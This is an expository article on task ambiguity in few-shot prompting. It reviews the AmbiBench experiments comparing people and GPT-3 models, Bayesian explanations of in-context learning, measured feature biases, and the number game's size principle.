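The models did better with identifying examples than with ambiguous ones in all twelve comparisons. In the sports task, both models did better with two identifying examples than with eight ambiguous ones. The theory also suggests that the gap between the two kinds should widen as examples are added. In the sports task it did, growing from 5 to 40 percentage points for the smaller model. In the people task, it stayed at about 17 points for the smaller model and shrank slightly for the larger one. The larger model did worse there with eight examples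 than with two, whichever kind it was given.

The two pools contained different facts, so they may have differed in more than ambiguity. The identifying pairs might also have been more familiar to the model, or more like the test questions. A model that followed a reasonable but unintended rule that fit the ambiguous pairs got no credit.

A second experiment avoids these problems by using arithmetic. The possible tasks were addition, subtraction and multiplication, all modulo 17 (the remainder after dividing by 17). All three give 0 for the inputs 0 and 0, so that example does not help identify the task. Some other inputs give a different result for each operation, so a single example identifies the task. The researchers varied the share of such inputs and calculated how an ideal Bayesian learner would respond to between 1 and 64 examples.

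With no identifying inputs, the evidence for addition was zero at every length, including 64. When a quarter of the inputs were identifying, the probability left on the two wrong tasks averaged 50% after one example, 22% after four and about 1% after sixteen. When all the inputs were identifying, that probability was 4% after one example.

### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

In 2020, GPT-3 could fit at most about a hundred short examples in its prompt. Current models can take hundreds or thousands, so a user might be able to resolve the ambiguity by supplying more.

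A few hundred random examples are usually enough to separate rules that disagree fairly often. If the anger and refund rules disagree on 5% of messages, 300 random messages will include about fifteen that separate them, and the chance of none is about one in five million. Fifteen consistent examples can overcome a strong prior. But if two rules disagree on only one message in a thousand, the same 300 messages have only a 26% chance of including one that separates them, and a model might treat a single odd label as a mistake.

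Large collections of examples tend to come from a single source and share its accidental correlations. Three hundred X-rays from the same two hospitals will mostly carry the metal tokens that let the pneumonia classifier identify the hospital. Adding more scans from those hospitals doesn't remove the correlation between the tokens and the diagnosis. Somebody also has to label the examples, which is the work that prompting was supposed to avoid.

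Uninformative examples may even make the task harder to infer. Tong and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on their arithmetic problem. They kept the average number of identifying examples at sixteen and added uninformative ones. The networks' average error in inferring the task was 1.4% with sixteen examples, all identifying, 2.9% with 32 examples in total, and 4.8% with 64. Chance variation in the number of identifying examples seems to explain only a little of the increase. However, the networks had trained on evenly mixed inputs, so a prompt with dozens of copies of "0, 0 → 0" was unlike anything in their training. A large language model, trained on plenty of repetitive text, might cope better.

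## AmbiBench: the same ambiguous tasks given to people and to models

We can calculate the best that any learner could do with a set of examples, but we need an experiment to find out how close people and language models come. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin and colleagues gave both the same deliberately ambiguous prompts, using a set of tasks they called AmbiBench.

Ordinary benchmarks are little use for studying task ambiguity because their designers try to make every task clear. Earlier research had suggested that models often succeed by using superficial cues, such as the format of the examples or the list of possible labels. Those cues can't help in AmbiBench because they are the same whichever task is intended.

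### Two features in every sentence

Every AmbiBench sentence has two features, each with two possible values. The label, X or Y, depends on only one of the features.

| First feature | Second feature | Example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Human or animal | Indoor or outdoor place | The duck is in the canyon. |
| Religious or secular leader | "He" or "she" | She is in the theatre with the bishop. |
| Proper or common noun | Negated or affirmed | Jane Goodall may not be in the museum. |

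AmbiBench has six tasks in three pairs. A program writes the sentences by filling templates from short lists, such as ten animals and ten indoor places, so the researchers can control exactly how ambiguous each prompt is. They left out features such as capital letters and full stops, which people might find much easier to represent than models do.

A prompt built from the first template looks like this:

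```
Output 'X' if the sentence contains a [category withheld] and 'Y' otherwise.
The critic is in the museum.
>X
The bear is in the lagoon.
>Y
The surveyor is in the canyon.
>
```

The words in square brackets are part of the prompt, so the reader knows that some category matters but not which. The first example describes a human indoors and the second an animal outdoors. Both labels fit either of two rules, X for humans or X for indoor places. The surveyor is a human outdoors, so the first rule gives X and the second gives Y. An informative instruction would name the category in the brackets, and the answer would be clear.

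The program chose at random which value of the feature would get the label X. A second prompt format marked sentences and labels with the letters Q and A instead of an arrow, and the reported scores average the two formats. The odd phrase in brackets seems not to have affected the results. When the researchers replaced it with the made-up word "wug", the two models they checked did about as well.

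Most of the models came from OpenAI. Four of them, ada, babbage, curie and davinci, from smallest to largest, were trained only to predict text. Curie has 6.7 billion weights and davinci has 175 billion. OpenAI also offered versions trained with human feedback, such as text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Models from other developers included Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a text predictor from AI21 with 178 billion weights, and T0++, an 11-billion-weight model fine-tuned on a large collection of written instructions.

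The researchers recruited 180 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and paid them $12 to $13 an hour. Each person saw only one prompt or one series of examples, because practice on earlier prompts would have given them an unfair advantage over a model, which starts every prompt afresh. Participants typed their answers into a text box, as a model would, instead of clicking on one of two options.

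### When two examples leave the choice open

In the first experiment, the learner saw two labelled examples and had to label a third sentence, as in the prompt above. Either of the two features could always explain the labels in the examples. The instruction either named the right feature (informative) or withheld it (redacted). Each model answered 720 prompts with each kind of instruction, while 33 people saw the informative instruction and 51 saw the redacted one.

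With the informative instruction, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks. The two large models trained with human feedback, text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002, came close. All the other models did relatively poorly, including the large models without this training, davinci and Jurassic-1 Jumbo, and the smaller models with it. Tamkin and colleagues concluded that a model had to be both large and trained with human feedback to follow even this simple instruction reliably.

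The human scores rest on very few answers, since 33 people were spread over six tasks, with five or six on each. Even if each person had a 10% chance of error, everyone on a given task would be right more than half the time. The result shows that people found the instruction easy, but there are too few answers to measure by how much they beat the best models.

With the redacted instruction, people and many of the models got about 50% right. Some of the text predictors did worse because they often answered with a different letter, such as Z. The researchers interpret the 50% as random guessing between X and Y. But the third sentence always separated the two features, so an answer of X or Y was right for one task in the pair and wrong for the other. Any learner that gives only those answers will therefore average 50%, even one that always goes by the subject and gets every subject prompt right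 and every location prompt wrong. Only the scores on separate tasks can distinguish guessing from a consistent preference.

When negation determined the label, people were right 100% of the time, although nothing in the prompt identified negation as the relevant feature. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation is especially noticeable to people but not to models. This would be a feature bias, a learner's tendency to follow one feature rather than another that predicts the labels equally well.

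With 51 people and six tasks, only eight or nine can have seen negation prompts. If they had all guessed, the chance of all being right would have been about 1 in 256 or 1 in 512. Across the six tasks, the chance of at least one perfect score by luck was roughly 1% to 2%, so a real preference seems likelier. But people who always went by negation would have got every prompt wrong when the intended feature was the proper noun. The 100% therefore shows what people assumed, which matched what the researchers intended in half of those prompts.

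### From one example to twenty

In the second experiment, every prompt had the redacted instruction, so only the examples could show which feature mattered. The learner labelled twenty sentences one at a time and saw the correct label after each. This time the program chose the two features independently, with even odds for each value. The researchers tested 96 people, sixteen for each feature, and again gave each model 720 prompts.

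It is possible to work out how fast the ambiguity should disappear. For the first pair of features there are four possible rules, because X can stand for humans, animals, indoor places or outdoor places. The first label rules out two of them. If "The critic is in the museum" has the label X, then X stands for humans or for indoor places. A later sentence separates these two rules if it has a human outdoors or an animal indoors, which happens half the time. After m examples, where m is at least 1, the chance that both rules still fit is:

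```
P(unresolved) = (1/2)^(m−1)
```

After twenty examples this is about 1 in 524,000, which agrees with the paper's description of the task by then as "almost certainly unambiguous".

Tamkin and colleagues compared people and models with a "Bayesian oracle", an imaginary learner that knows all the possible rules in advance. According to the paper, it answers perfectly once the examples have settled the task and "performs at chance otherwise". Taken literally, it gets half the unresolved cases wrong:

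```
oracle accuracy = 1 − (1/2) × (1/2)^(m−1) = 1 − 2^(−m)
```

The paper also says that the oracle represents how well an optimal learner could do, and this is not quite right. Suppose the only example so far is the critic in the museum, labelled X, and the next sentence is "The hiker is in the restaurant". Both remaining rules give X, so there is no need to guess. The two rules agree on half of all sentences. A learner that makes full use of Bayes' rule therefore gets only a quarter of the unresolved cases wrong:

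```
full Bayesian accuracy = 1 − (1/4) × (1/2)^(m−1) = 1 − 2^(−(m+1))
```

The last column of the table below is for a cruder learner, which remembers the label for each of the four kinds of sentence, such as "human indoors", and guesses when it sees a new kind.

| Examples seen | Chance task is unresolved | Oracle as described | Full Bayesian learner | Learner that remembers four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
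| 1 | 100% | 50% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 71.9% |
| 3 | 25% | 87.5% | 93.8% | 78.9% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 96.9% | 98.4% | 88.1% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 99.9% | 99.95% | 97.2% |

The oracle as described is always one example behind the full Bayesian learner. A model that was right 70% of the time after one example would beat the oracle and still fall short of the best possible score. This doesn't undermine the paper's main comparison, because every model did considerably worse than the oracle and was therefore even further behind the full Bayesian learner.

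To the researchers' surprise, text-davinci-002 did significantly better than the human participants, and text-davinci-003 also beat them. People did about as well as Jurassic-1 Jumbo and curie, which did better than the remaining OpenAI models. Curie reliably beat davinci, even though davinci has about 26 times as many weights. Training on human feedback dramatically improved accuracy at davinci's size but lowered it at curie's size.

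The paper does not explain the curie results. By the end of a series, even the smallest model always answered X or Y, so failure to understand the format doesn't explain why the smaller models did badly. T0++ did have trouble with the format. It answered with nouns when the prompt used arrows, and it was still only near chance when the prompt used the letters Q and A. In the 2023 conference version, Tamkin and colleagues added Flan-T5, another model fine-tuned on written instructions, and it also did worse than OpenAI's models. So fine-tuning on instructions isn't enough by itself to make a model good at these tasks.

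It's also hard to say which part of human feedback training helped text-davinci-002. OpenAI had not released the sizes of its feedback-trained models, which may also have differed from the plain versions in training data. In the conference abstract, Tamkin and colleagues credit reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for responses people prefer. In the paper itself, they mention only training on human feedback data and on highly rated model outputs, which is a broader description.

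The human scores also need careful interpretation. Most participants spent four to eight minutes on the twenty sentences, did not seem to be guessing, and left thoughtful comments. But people in the pilot studies had quit in confusion, so the researchers added a short introduction warning that the pattern might become clear only over time. They also caution against calling the models' performance "superhuman", since the participants were one particular sample and may have been tired or distracted.

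### How to read the scores

An average score on this test has to be above 75% to show by itself that a model used the labels after the first. A learner that decides after the first label that the subject matters, and never reconsiders, scores 100% when the subject does matter. It scores 50% when the location matters, because the two rules agree on half the sentences. Its average is therefore 75%, although it ignored nineteen of the twenty labels.

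High scores late in a series don't show that the learner found the feature either. The learner that remembers four kinds of sentence reaches 99.8% by the last of the twenty examples, though it never uses the fact that one of the two features is irrelevant. Early scores are more informative. After three examples, this learner is right 79% of the time, compared with 94% for the full Bayesian learner.

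The oracle also has an advantage that neither the participants nor the models had, because it knows from the start that only two features can matter. A person might reasonably wonder whether X stands for long words, dangerous places or people with university degrees. Suppose a learner takes K features seriously, and each wrong feature fits a new label half the time. After m examples, the average number of wrong features that still fit is:

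```
(K − 1) / 2^(m−1)
```

The oracle considers only two features, so it has one wrong feature left after the first example, while a learner considering 33 features needs six examples to narrow the wrong ones down to one. That learner could therefore be five examples behind the oracle without making any error of reasoning. Some of the shortfall in both people and models may come from considering more rules than the researchers had in mind.

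### Fine-tuning on ambiguous prompts

The success of text-davinci-002 was somewhat puzzling because OpenAI described its human feedback training as practice at following instructions, not at choosing between tasks. Tamkin and colleagues based a possible explanation on OpenAI's report that some training prompts contained an instruction followed by a few examples. If some of those instructions were ambiguous, the model might have learned to interpret them from the examples.

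OpenAI had not released the data, so the researchers tried the idea on a small scale. They fine-tuned davinci, which had not been trained with human feedback, on four of the six AmbiBench tasks and tested it on the other two. They did this three times, so that each task was held out once. The training set had 272 prompts, 68 per task, each with 4 to 20 examples. The test used 240 prompts.

They also fine-tuned davinci on a control set of unambiguous prompts with the same kinds of sentences and labels. Only one feature varied within each prompt. If the place determined the label, for instance, the sentences might have both indoor and outdoor places but only human subjects.

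Fine-tuning on the ambiguous prompts closed the gap between davinci and text-davinci-002 on all three test pairs. Over the first eight examples, the fine-tuned models seemed to do better than text-davinci-002, though they fell short of the oracle. The control models did not improve.

The control makes this the most convincing result in the paper. Davinci could have learned from either fine-tuning set that the answers are X and Y and that they depend on a category mentioned in the sentence. Only the ambiguous set trained it to drop a feature that had fitted the earlier labels when a new label contradicted it. That training carried over to features that had never determined a label during fine-tuning.

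It is unknown how far the effect of this fine-tuning extends beyond the test pair. That pair had the same structure as the training pairs, with two features in a short sentence, one of them irrelevant. Some of the vocabulary also overlapped, since the templates for the other two pairs mention indoor places too, and the list of professions reappears among the common nouns. The researchers suggest that such fine-tuning may give models a general ability to handle ambiguous tasks, but they didn't test the fine-tuned models on anything outside AmbiBench.

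The result suggests a possible explanation for text-davinci-002's success. A few hundred ambiguous prompts would have been enough, so OpenAI's much larger dataset may plausibly have included enough of them by accident. But text-curie-001 presumably learned from similar data, and it did worse than plain curie. Perhaps only large models benefit, but nobody tested this by fine-tuning curie on the ambiguous prompts.

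Later work suggests caution about what this kind of fine-tuning teaches. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) studied models that infer a user's preferences and recommend something suitable. It points out that a model can make the same choices as a Bayesian learner without forming the same beliefs, because many beliefs lead to the same choice. AmbiBench records only the choice between X and Y. What the model learns to imitate also matters. Fine-tuning on correct answers gave disappointing results in the preference task, while correct labels were enough in AmbiBench.

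### Labelling correctly without naming the rule

A user might hope to check whether a model has worked out the intended task by asking it. Tamkin and colleagues tried this with the two best models. After twenty labelled examples, they asked text-davinci-002 what the withheld category was. They asked text-davinci-003 for its best guess, because it tended to reply that it could not answer without more context.

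The models sometimes named the right category, mostly when it was religious leaders or proper nouns. They struggled on the other four tasks. In some answers they named a wrong category, such as animals when the labels depended on outdoor places, and in others they named none, as in "The category is withheld". The test was small, with ten answers per task from one model and twenty from the other, and the researchers sorted the answers by hand.

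One possible reason is that the models never identified a feature. A learner that memorizes a label for each of the four kinds of sentence gets almost everything right by the end but has no category to report. Or the models may represent the task but not put it into words when asked. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* gives some support to the second idea. It examined the attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a prompt to another, in a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. In prompts that asked for opposites, the output of some heads translated into words such as "opposite" and "reverse", which describe the task rather than the answer.

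Most of these heads were active whether the prompt had an instruction or only examples, and they generally became more active as the number of examples grew. One prompt was meant to match products to their makers but included the ambiguous pair "Hwasong-6: North Korea", where North Korea could be the maker of the missile or the country it comes from. The model then answered "America" instead of "Dodge" for the Bluesmobile, a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*. Prompts with such a pair activated the heads for "producer" less and those for "country" more. But these tasks have familiar one-word names, and it isn't clear that a model would represent "X for outdoor places" in the same way.

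Other models have had trouble stating rules they can apply. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) found that a fine-tuned GPT-3 often identified the right word but gave the wrong rule. For example, when the rule was that the text contained "broke", its answer was that "broke" was the fourth word and was not capitalized.

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) reports more success with GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023. GPT-4 had to learn the meaning of a made-up word such as "wudsy" from labelled descriptions of objects that varied in size, colour and shape, and it wrote down the rule it had inferred before labelling each new set of objects. For rules that combined features with words like "and", "or" and "not", 96.3% of its labels agreed with the rule it had just written. That is much better than the AmbiBench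 result, although GPT-4 wrote the rule first and may simply have followed it when labelling.

The stated rule was often not the intended one. By the end, GPT-4's rule fitted every label it had seen in only 44.1% of cases, against 82.4% for a Bayesian program designed to imitate human learners. When the word meant "blue circle", GPT-4's rule was "large and blue", which fitted 85% of the labels. A user who asks a model what the task is may therefore get an honest answer that shows the model has misunderstood, though text-davinci-002 usually could not give an answer that useful.

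### A name that changes the server

Tamkin and colleagues also tried a more practical example. Suppose an employee wants a model to write commands that create online storage for different people on Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing provider. The prompt has two solved examples, and both happen to involve Japanese names and a data centre in Japan. One of the commands is:

```
aws s3 mb s3://bucket-for-sato --region ap-northeast-1
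```

The last part sets the location of the data centre. The next request is for someone called Margaret Richards. The examples fit both the rule "always use the data centre in Japan" and the rule "choose a data centre to suit the person's name".

Text-davinci-002 varied in which rule it followed, depending on the name. The researchers tested ten White American, ten Indian and ten Greek names. The model moved the storage out of Japan far more often with the American names than with the others, typically to the United States or Europe. It was therefore not applying the second rule consistently, since an Indian or Greek name is just as good a reason to choose somewhere other than Japan.

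To resolve the ambiguity, the researchers added a third solved request, with a name of the same national origin as the test names and the data centre still in Japan. The model then chose Japan almost every time for other names of that origin. They did not report whether an American name in the examples would also have corrected the model's answers for Greek names.

This is a small test of one model, but it shows two problems that the X and Y tasks can't. The error is easy to miss, because the command works and the location may be one of many settings. The model also treats people differently according to where their names seem to come from, which the employee never asked for and might not think to check.

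### Newer models and other tests

AmbiBench is deliberately simple, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge what this leaves out. Each prompt involves a choice between two features, whereas a real request may fit any number of tasks. The sentences come from templates, and the possible categories are obvious to a person once someone points them out. The comparison with people used only a few dozen paid participants in each condition. OpenAI has since retired the models it supplied, so nobody can repeat the original comparison exactly.

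No one seems to have published a rerun of AmbiBench on models from 2025 or 2026. A different benchmark, also called *AmbiBench* (2026), has 240 tasks for agents that operate phone apps, with instructions at four levels of clarity. Most newer tests of ambiguity also involve agents. *Ambig-DS* (2026), for example, uses 112 data-science tasks to test whether an agent asks for clarification or goes ahead. The related benchmarks that *AM-Bench* lists are mostly about carrying out long tasks, avoiding risky actions and asking users questions. They don't measure how many labelled examples a learner needs to settle on the intended task.

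Tong and colleagues tested newer models with ambiguous and identifying examples, but without human participants. Loo and colleagues made the closest later comparison with people. They tested language models on 112 rules from an earlier study by Piantadosi and others, in which about 22 people worked through each list of objects. The table shows accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, when the learner had seen most of the labels.

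| Learner | Rules using "and", "or", "not" | Rules comparing objects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma, 7 billion weights | 96.9% | 78.4% |

GPT-4 did better than people on the simpler rules but worse on rules that compare objects, such as "the only blue object in the set". Gemma, a small Google model that Loo and colleagues used as a plain text predictor, came close to people or beat them on both kinds of rule. In 2022, only models that were both very large and trained with human feedback did that well against people on AmbiBench. The tasks are different, and the people and models in the newer comparison had about 75 labelled objects instead of twenty sentences, but the result casts doubt on whether a model needs either large size or human feedback training to learn a rule from examples as well as people do.

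A still smaller model can do the intended task despite many ambiguous examples if it has learned that task well. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) gave a version of Gemma with 2 billion weights ten examples of turning verbs into the past tense. Verbs that don't change, such as "put", also fit the simpler task of copying the word. Seven of the ten examples used such verbs, but the model still got 95% right, and most of its errors were copies. It relied on the other three examples, which ruled out copying. When the researchers replaced its internal representations of those three with ones from ambiguous prompts, accuracy fell almost to zero.

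Current models are far more capable than text-davinci-002 and would probably come much closer to the oracle over twenty examples. But they would still average 50% on the two-example prompts with the redacted instruction.

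## What models and people assume when the examples leave a choice

The average scores of about 50% on AmbiBench's two-example prompts could not show which task a learner had assumed. That assumption depends on the learner's prior, and a language model's prior comes mostly from its training text.

### Tasks met in pretraining

Many later papers build on *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). Its explanation starts from the fact that a document tends to be of one kind throughout. A short biography, for example, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model predicts the next word better if it can infer the document's kind from the opening sentences. Xie and colleagues call this hidden kind a "latent concept".

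A prompt made of examples is then a rather odd document. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". On this account, the model infers what the lines have in common and continues in the same way. The shared concept plays the part of the task:

```
p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)
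```

The sum runs over the tasks in the pretraining text, and each one counts in proportion to its probability given the prompt.

Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, these predictions become as good as possible with enough examples. The intended task must appear in the pretraining text, and the model must have learned that text's statistics perfectly. Each example must also provide enough evidence about the task to outweigh the strangeness of the prompt, since real biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof covers text generated by hidden Markov models, simple random processes that move between unseen states and emit a word at each step.

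The theorem no longer applies if the examples cannot separate two tasks. Xie and colleagues show that the error can still be small then, because tasks that are hard to tell apart give similar outputs. But this holds only for new inputs of the same kind as the examples, so it does not cover a blue square when the examples were all red squares and blue circles.

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on small models trained on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. The models learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. Models trained on text from a single concept did not learn this way. A model trained on all five concepts could not learn a new one from examples, as expected if it can only choose between tasks it saw in training. Large models, however, can do tasks that their training text is very unlikely to have contained,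 such as AmbiBench's "X for outdoor places". Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might combine familiar parts, applying an operation such as copying to material it had not been paired with before.

For ambiguous prompts, it helps to split the probability of a task into three parts:

```
p(task | prompt)  is proportional to
    p(task) × product over examples of [ p(input | task) × p(label | input, task) ]
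```

If two tasks fit every label, the labels don't distinguish between them. The model's choice then depends on how common each task is in the training text and how often it comes with inputs like these. A list of labeled film reviews may suggest sentiment because people who label film reviews usually label them for sentiment.

Suppose nine in ten such lists sort by sentiment and one in ten by another rule that fits the examples equally well. A model that had learned this would give the sentiment label a probability of 90% whenever the two rules disagreed. If it always output the most likely label, it would follow sentiment every time, and it would do the same if that probability were 51%. So a perfectly consistent choice shows which task the prior favors but not how strongly. Measuring the strength requires adding evidence for the other task and seeing how much it takes to change the answer.

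### Where models depart from Bayes' rule

A learner that applied Bayes' rule to independent examples would give the same answer whatever order they came in, because it would be multiplying the same factors. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) proves this. Real models are sensitive to order. When Xie and colleagues put sets of four examples into all 24 orders, the accuracy of their small transformer differed by 10 to 40 percentage points between orders of the same set. Some sensitivity is reasonable in a model of running text, where order usually affects meaning, but it's hard to see how that could justify differences that large.

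Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a different test. Suppose a prompt lists 50 tosses of a biased coin. A model can predict the next toss directly, or it can first make up 25 more tosses, add them to the prompt, and predict from the longer list. The made-up tosses contain no new information about the coin, so the two predictions should agree when averaged over many runs. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and any exact Bayesian learner has it when the order of the data doesn't matter.

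Most of the models passed with 25 made-up tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but they failed more often with 100. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. That seems right if the term is meant exactly, but they also point out that even a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long sequence. Labelling one new input after a few examples is a much shorter task.

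Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) treat these departures as a matter of degree in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. The order of the examples changed the models' predictions, but the predictions were still closer to the Bayesian answer than to the observed frequencies. This difference in closeness was largest when there was little data, which is also when the two answers are furthest apart. After one toss that lands heads, the observed frequency of heads is 100%, but a Bayesian who began by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely would give the next toss a 67% chance of landing heads.

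Models may approximate Bayesian prediction worst when the task is most ambiguous. In *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences from about 12,000 possible hidden rules, for which they could calculate the exact Bayesian prediction. The models departed from it most a few tokens into a sequence, when many rules still fitted. The gap was smaller in larger models but didn't disappear. The researchers attribute it to transformers spending about the same computation on every token, although weighing many candidate rules takes more computation than applying one.

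*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that Xie and colleagues' result was not proved for arbitrary natural-language prompts, although small transformers can come close to exact Bayesian predictions in controlled tests. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked recent models to state their probabilities as evidence came in. The models generally violated Bayes' rule, but did far better when they could reason at length and run code. The probabilities a model states may differ from the ones that determine its labels, so this result doesn't establish how models handle a few labelled examples.

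Bayes' rule still seems useful as a rough guide to models' choices, since it separates the evidence in the examples from the model's prior assumptions. But it doesn't specify what those assumptions are for a particular model, so we need experiments to find out.

### Sentiment or punctuation

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) measured such preferences in two GPT-3 models from the AmbiBench tests, the plain davinci and the feedback-trained text-davinci-002.

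Each prompt had 16 examples, eight labelled 1 and eight labelled 0, and two features predicted the labels equally well. In one prompt, the examples labelled 1 were favourable film reviews and those labelled 0 were unfavourable restaurant reviews, so the labels could depend on sentiment or on topic. The researchers then tested the model on 1,200 inputs for which the two features gave different labels, such as favourable restaurant reviews. They repeated this with three random sets of examples and averaged the results.

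Their measure, h-accuracy, is the share of test inputs on which the model's label f(x) matches the label h(x) that a given feature would produce:

```
h-accuracy = (number of test inputs with f(x) = h(x)) / (number of test inputs)
```

There are two labels and the two features always disagree on the test inputs, so their h-accuracies add up to 1. A model that always follows sentiment has an h-accuracy of 1 for sentiment and 0 for topic. If both are 0.5, the model has no overall feature bias.

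On reviews, both models strongly preferred sentiment, generally following it over topic, length, capital letters, the final punctuation mark, and particular words such as "food". On a set of online comments, where the choice was between toxicity and features such as length or the religion mentioned, neither model had a clear preference. The researchers could not say how these biases arise from pretraining. An explanation based on how often people label each kind of text would also have to explain the lack of a clear preference on comments, since people commonly label comments for toxicity.

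The two models differed on tasks with pairs of texts. In one of these, the dataset's label recorded whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment). Davinci tended to follow other features instead, though unevenly. When the alternative was the genre of the text, such as government documents or fiction, davinci followed genre on 88% of the test inputs, while text-davinci-002 did so on only 29%. Davinci followed the length of the second sentence 52% of the time, and negation only 42%.

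A model may favor genre partly because it can't judge entailment well. Judging entailment is hard, and Si and colleagues left out the smaller GPT-3 models because they often did no better than chance on such tasks. If davinci could barely detect entailment, genre was the only one of the two features it could use. H-accuracy can't distinguish this from a preference between two features that the model detects equally well. The researchers suggest that text-davinci-002's extra training may have included similar tasks, which could have changed the model's ability, its prior or both.

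They then tried four ways of steering the models towards a chosen feature. They replaced the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful ones such as "short" and "long", added an instruction, added a stock explanation after each example, or replaced half the examples with disambiguating ones. The table shows the percentage of cases in which text-davinci-002 followed the alternative feature instead of entailment.

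| Alternative feature | No change | Meaningful labels | Instruction | Explanations | Disambiguating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government or fiction | 29 | 96 | 71 | 76 | 66 |
| Government or telephone | 40 | 98 | 81 | 91 | 85 |
| Length of second sentence | 27 | 23 | 34 | 54 | 40 |
| Negation | 35 | 34 | 63 | 44 | 35 |
| Shared words | 39 | 36 | 35 | 42 | 52 |

Every method worked for genre. For the other three features, most methods helped little, and meaningful labels slightly reduced the model's use of each. The model seems to have been easy to steer towards features of meaning but hard to steer towards features of form. Davinci differed mainly in that instructions didn't help it on average, though the other three methods did.

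The preference for sentiment was especially strong. Text-davinci-002 kept following sentiment over punctuation even when eight of the 16 examples contradicted it. If labels are right 95% of the time, eight such examples favour the punctuation rule by 19^8, or about 17 billion to 1. No sensible prior seems likely to favour sentiment that strongly, particularly since a final exclamation mark is easy to detect. More plausibly, the model did not weigh the examples as Bayes' rule requires. Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may work partly by recognising familiar tasks, in which case a rule about final punctuation might hardly be a candidate.

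### The first number or the even number

A newer experiment, the number-list test in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found a preference that was just as consistent but much easier to overturn. The model never chose the even number when the examples also fitted "pick the first number", but chose it 94% of the time when the examples were clear.

The two kinds of prompt ended with the same lists, such as [1, 6], so the questions were equally hard. The model's 94% score shows that it could find the even number in these lists. If it had guessed between the two numbers on the ambiguous prompts because it could not tell which rule was meant, it would have been right about half the time. It scored 0%, so it must have consistently avoided the even number, presumably by always choosing the first number. Its h-accuracy on the ambiguous prompts was therefore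 0 for "even" and probably 1 for "first".

One contrary example seems to have been enough to reverse the preference. The paper's sample of a clear prompt has two examples. The first, [2, 5] → 2, fits both rules, and only the second, [3, 4] → 4, rules out the first number. Text-davinci-002, by contrast, had not switched from sentiment to punctuation after eight contrary examples, though both models had looked equally certain when the examples were ambiguous.

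The researchers also looked for signs of the two tasks in the attention heads whose outputs translate into task words. For picking the first number, those words included "first", "starting" and "beginning". Ambiguous prompts activated more "first" heads and fewer "even" heads than clear prompts did. An ambiguous prompt therefore seems to activate representations of both tasks to different degrees, roughly as one would expect if the model were comparing two candidate tasks.

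The evidence is weaker for "even" than for "first". The words listed for the "even" heads include "pair", "two" and "duo", which could just as well describe any list of two numbers. The researchers also only counted active heads in this experiment, which doesn't show that the heads caused the answers. They did have causal evidence from other tasks, such as naming a product's maker. In prompts that had produced wrong answers, they replaced the activity of the heads for the intended task with a stronger version of those heads' average activity in successful prompts. This corrected some answers, though how much the heads mattered varied greatly between tasks.

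### The size principle

Psychologists have used the "number game" to study how people choose between rules that fit the same examples. A player sees a few numbers between 1 and 100 that belong to a hidden concept, and judges which other numbers belong to it. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) describes ratings from eight people. After seeing only 16, they rated 64 about 50% likely to belong. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were almost certain that the other powers of two belonged, and thought that other even numbers such as 24 were possible and odd numbers such as 23 were extremely unlikely.

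All four numbers are even as well as being powers of two, so neither rule has been contradicted. Yet people move strongly towards powers of two. The usual explanation is that four numbers picked at random from the even numbers would be unlikely to all be powers of two. If each example is a random draw from the concept, the probability of n examples is:

```
p(examples | concept) = (1 / size of concept)^n
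```

There are six powers of two from 2 to 64 and 50 even numbers up to 100. Each example is therefore 50/6, or about 8.3, times as probable under "powers of two" as under "even numbers". After four examples, the ratio is (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1. This preference for the smaller concept that still fits is called the size principle.

| Numbers seen | Odds for powers of two from size alone | Odds if "even" starts out ten times as probable |
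|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.3 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 16, 8 | 69 to 1 | 6.9 to 1 |
| 16, 8, 2 | 579 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 4,823 to 1 | 482 to 1 |

The prior still matters, because size alone would always favour a list of the examples. The concept "2, 8, 16, 64 and nothing else" has four members and "powers of two" has six, so the four examples are about five times as probable under the first concept ((6/4)^4 ≈ 5.1). People don't usually conclude that the list is the concept, presumably because they consider such arbitrary concepts very unlikely to begin with.

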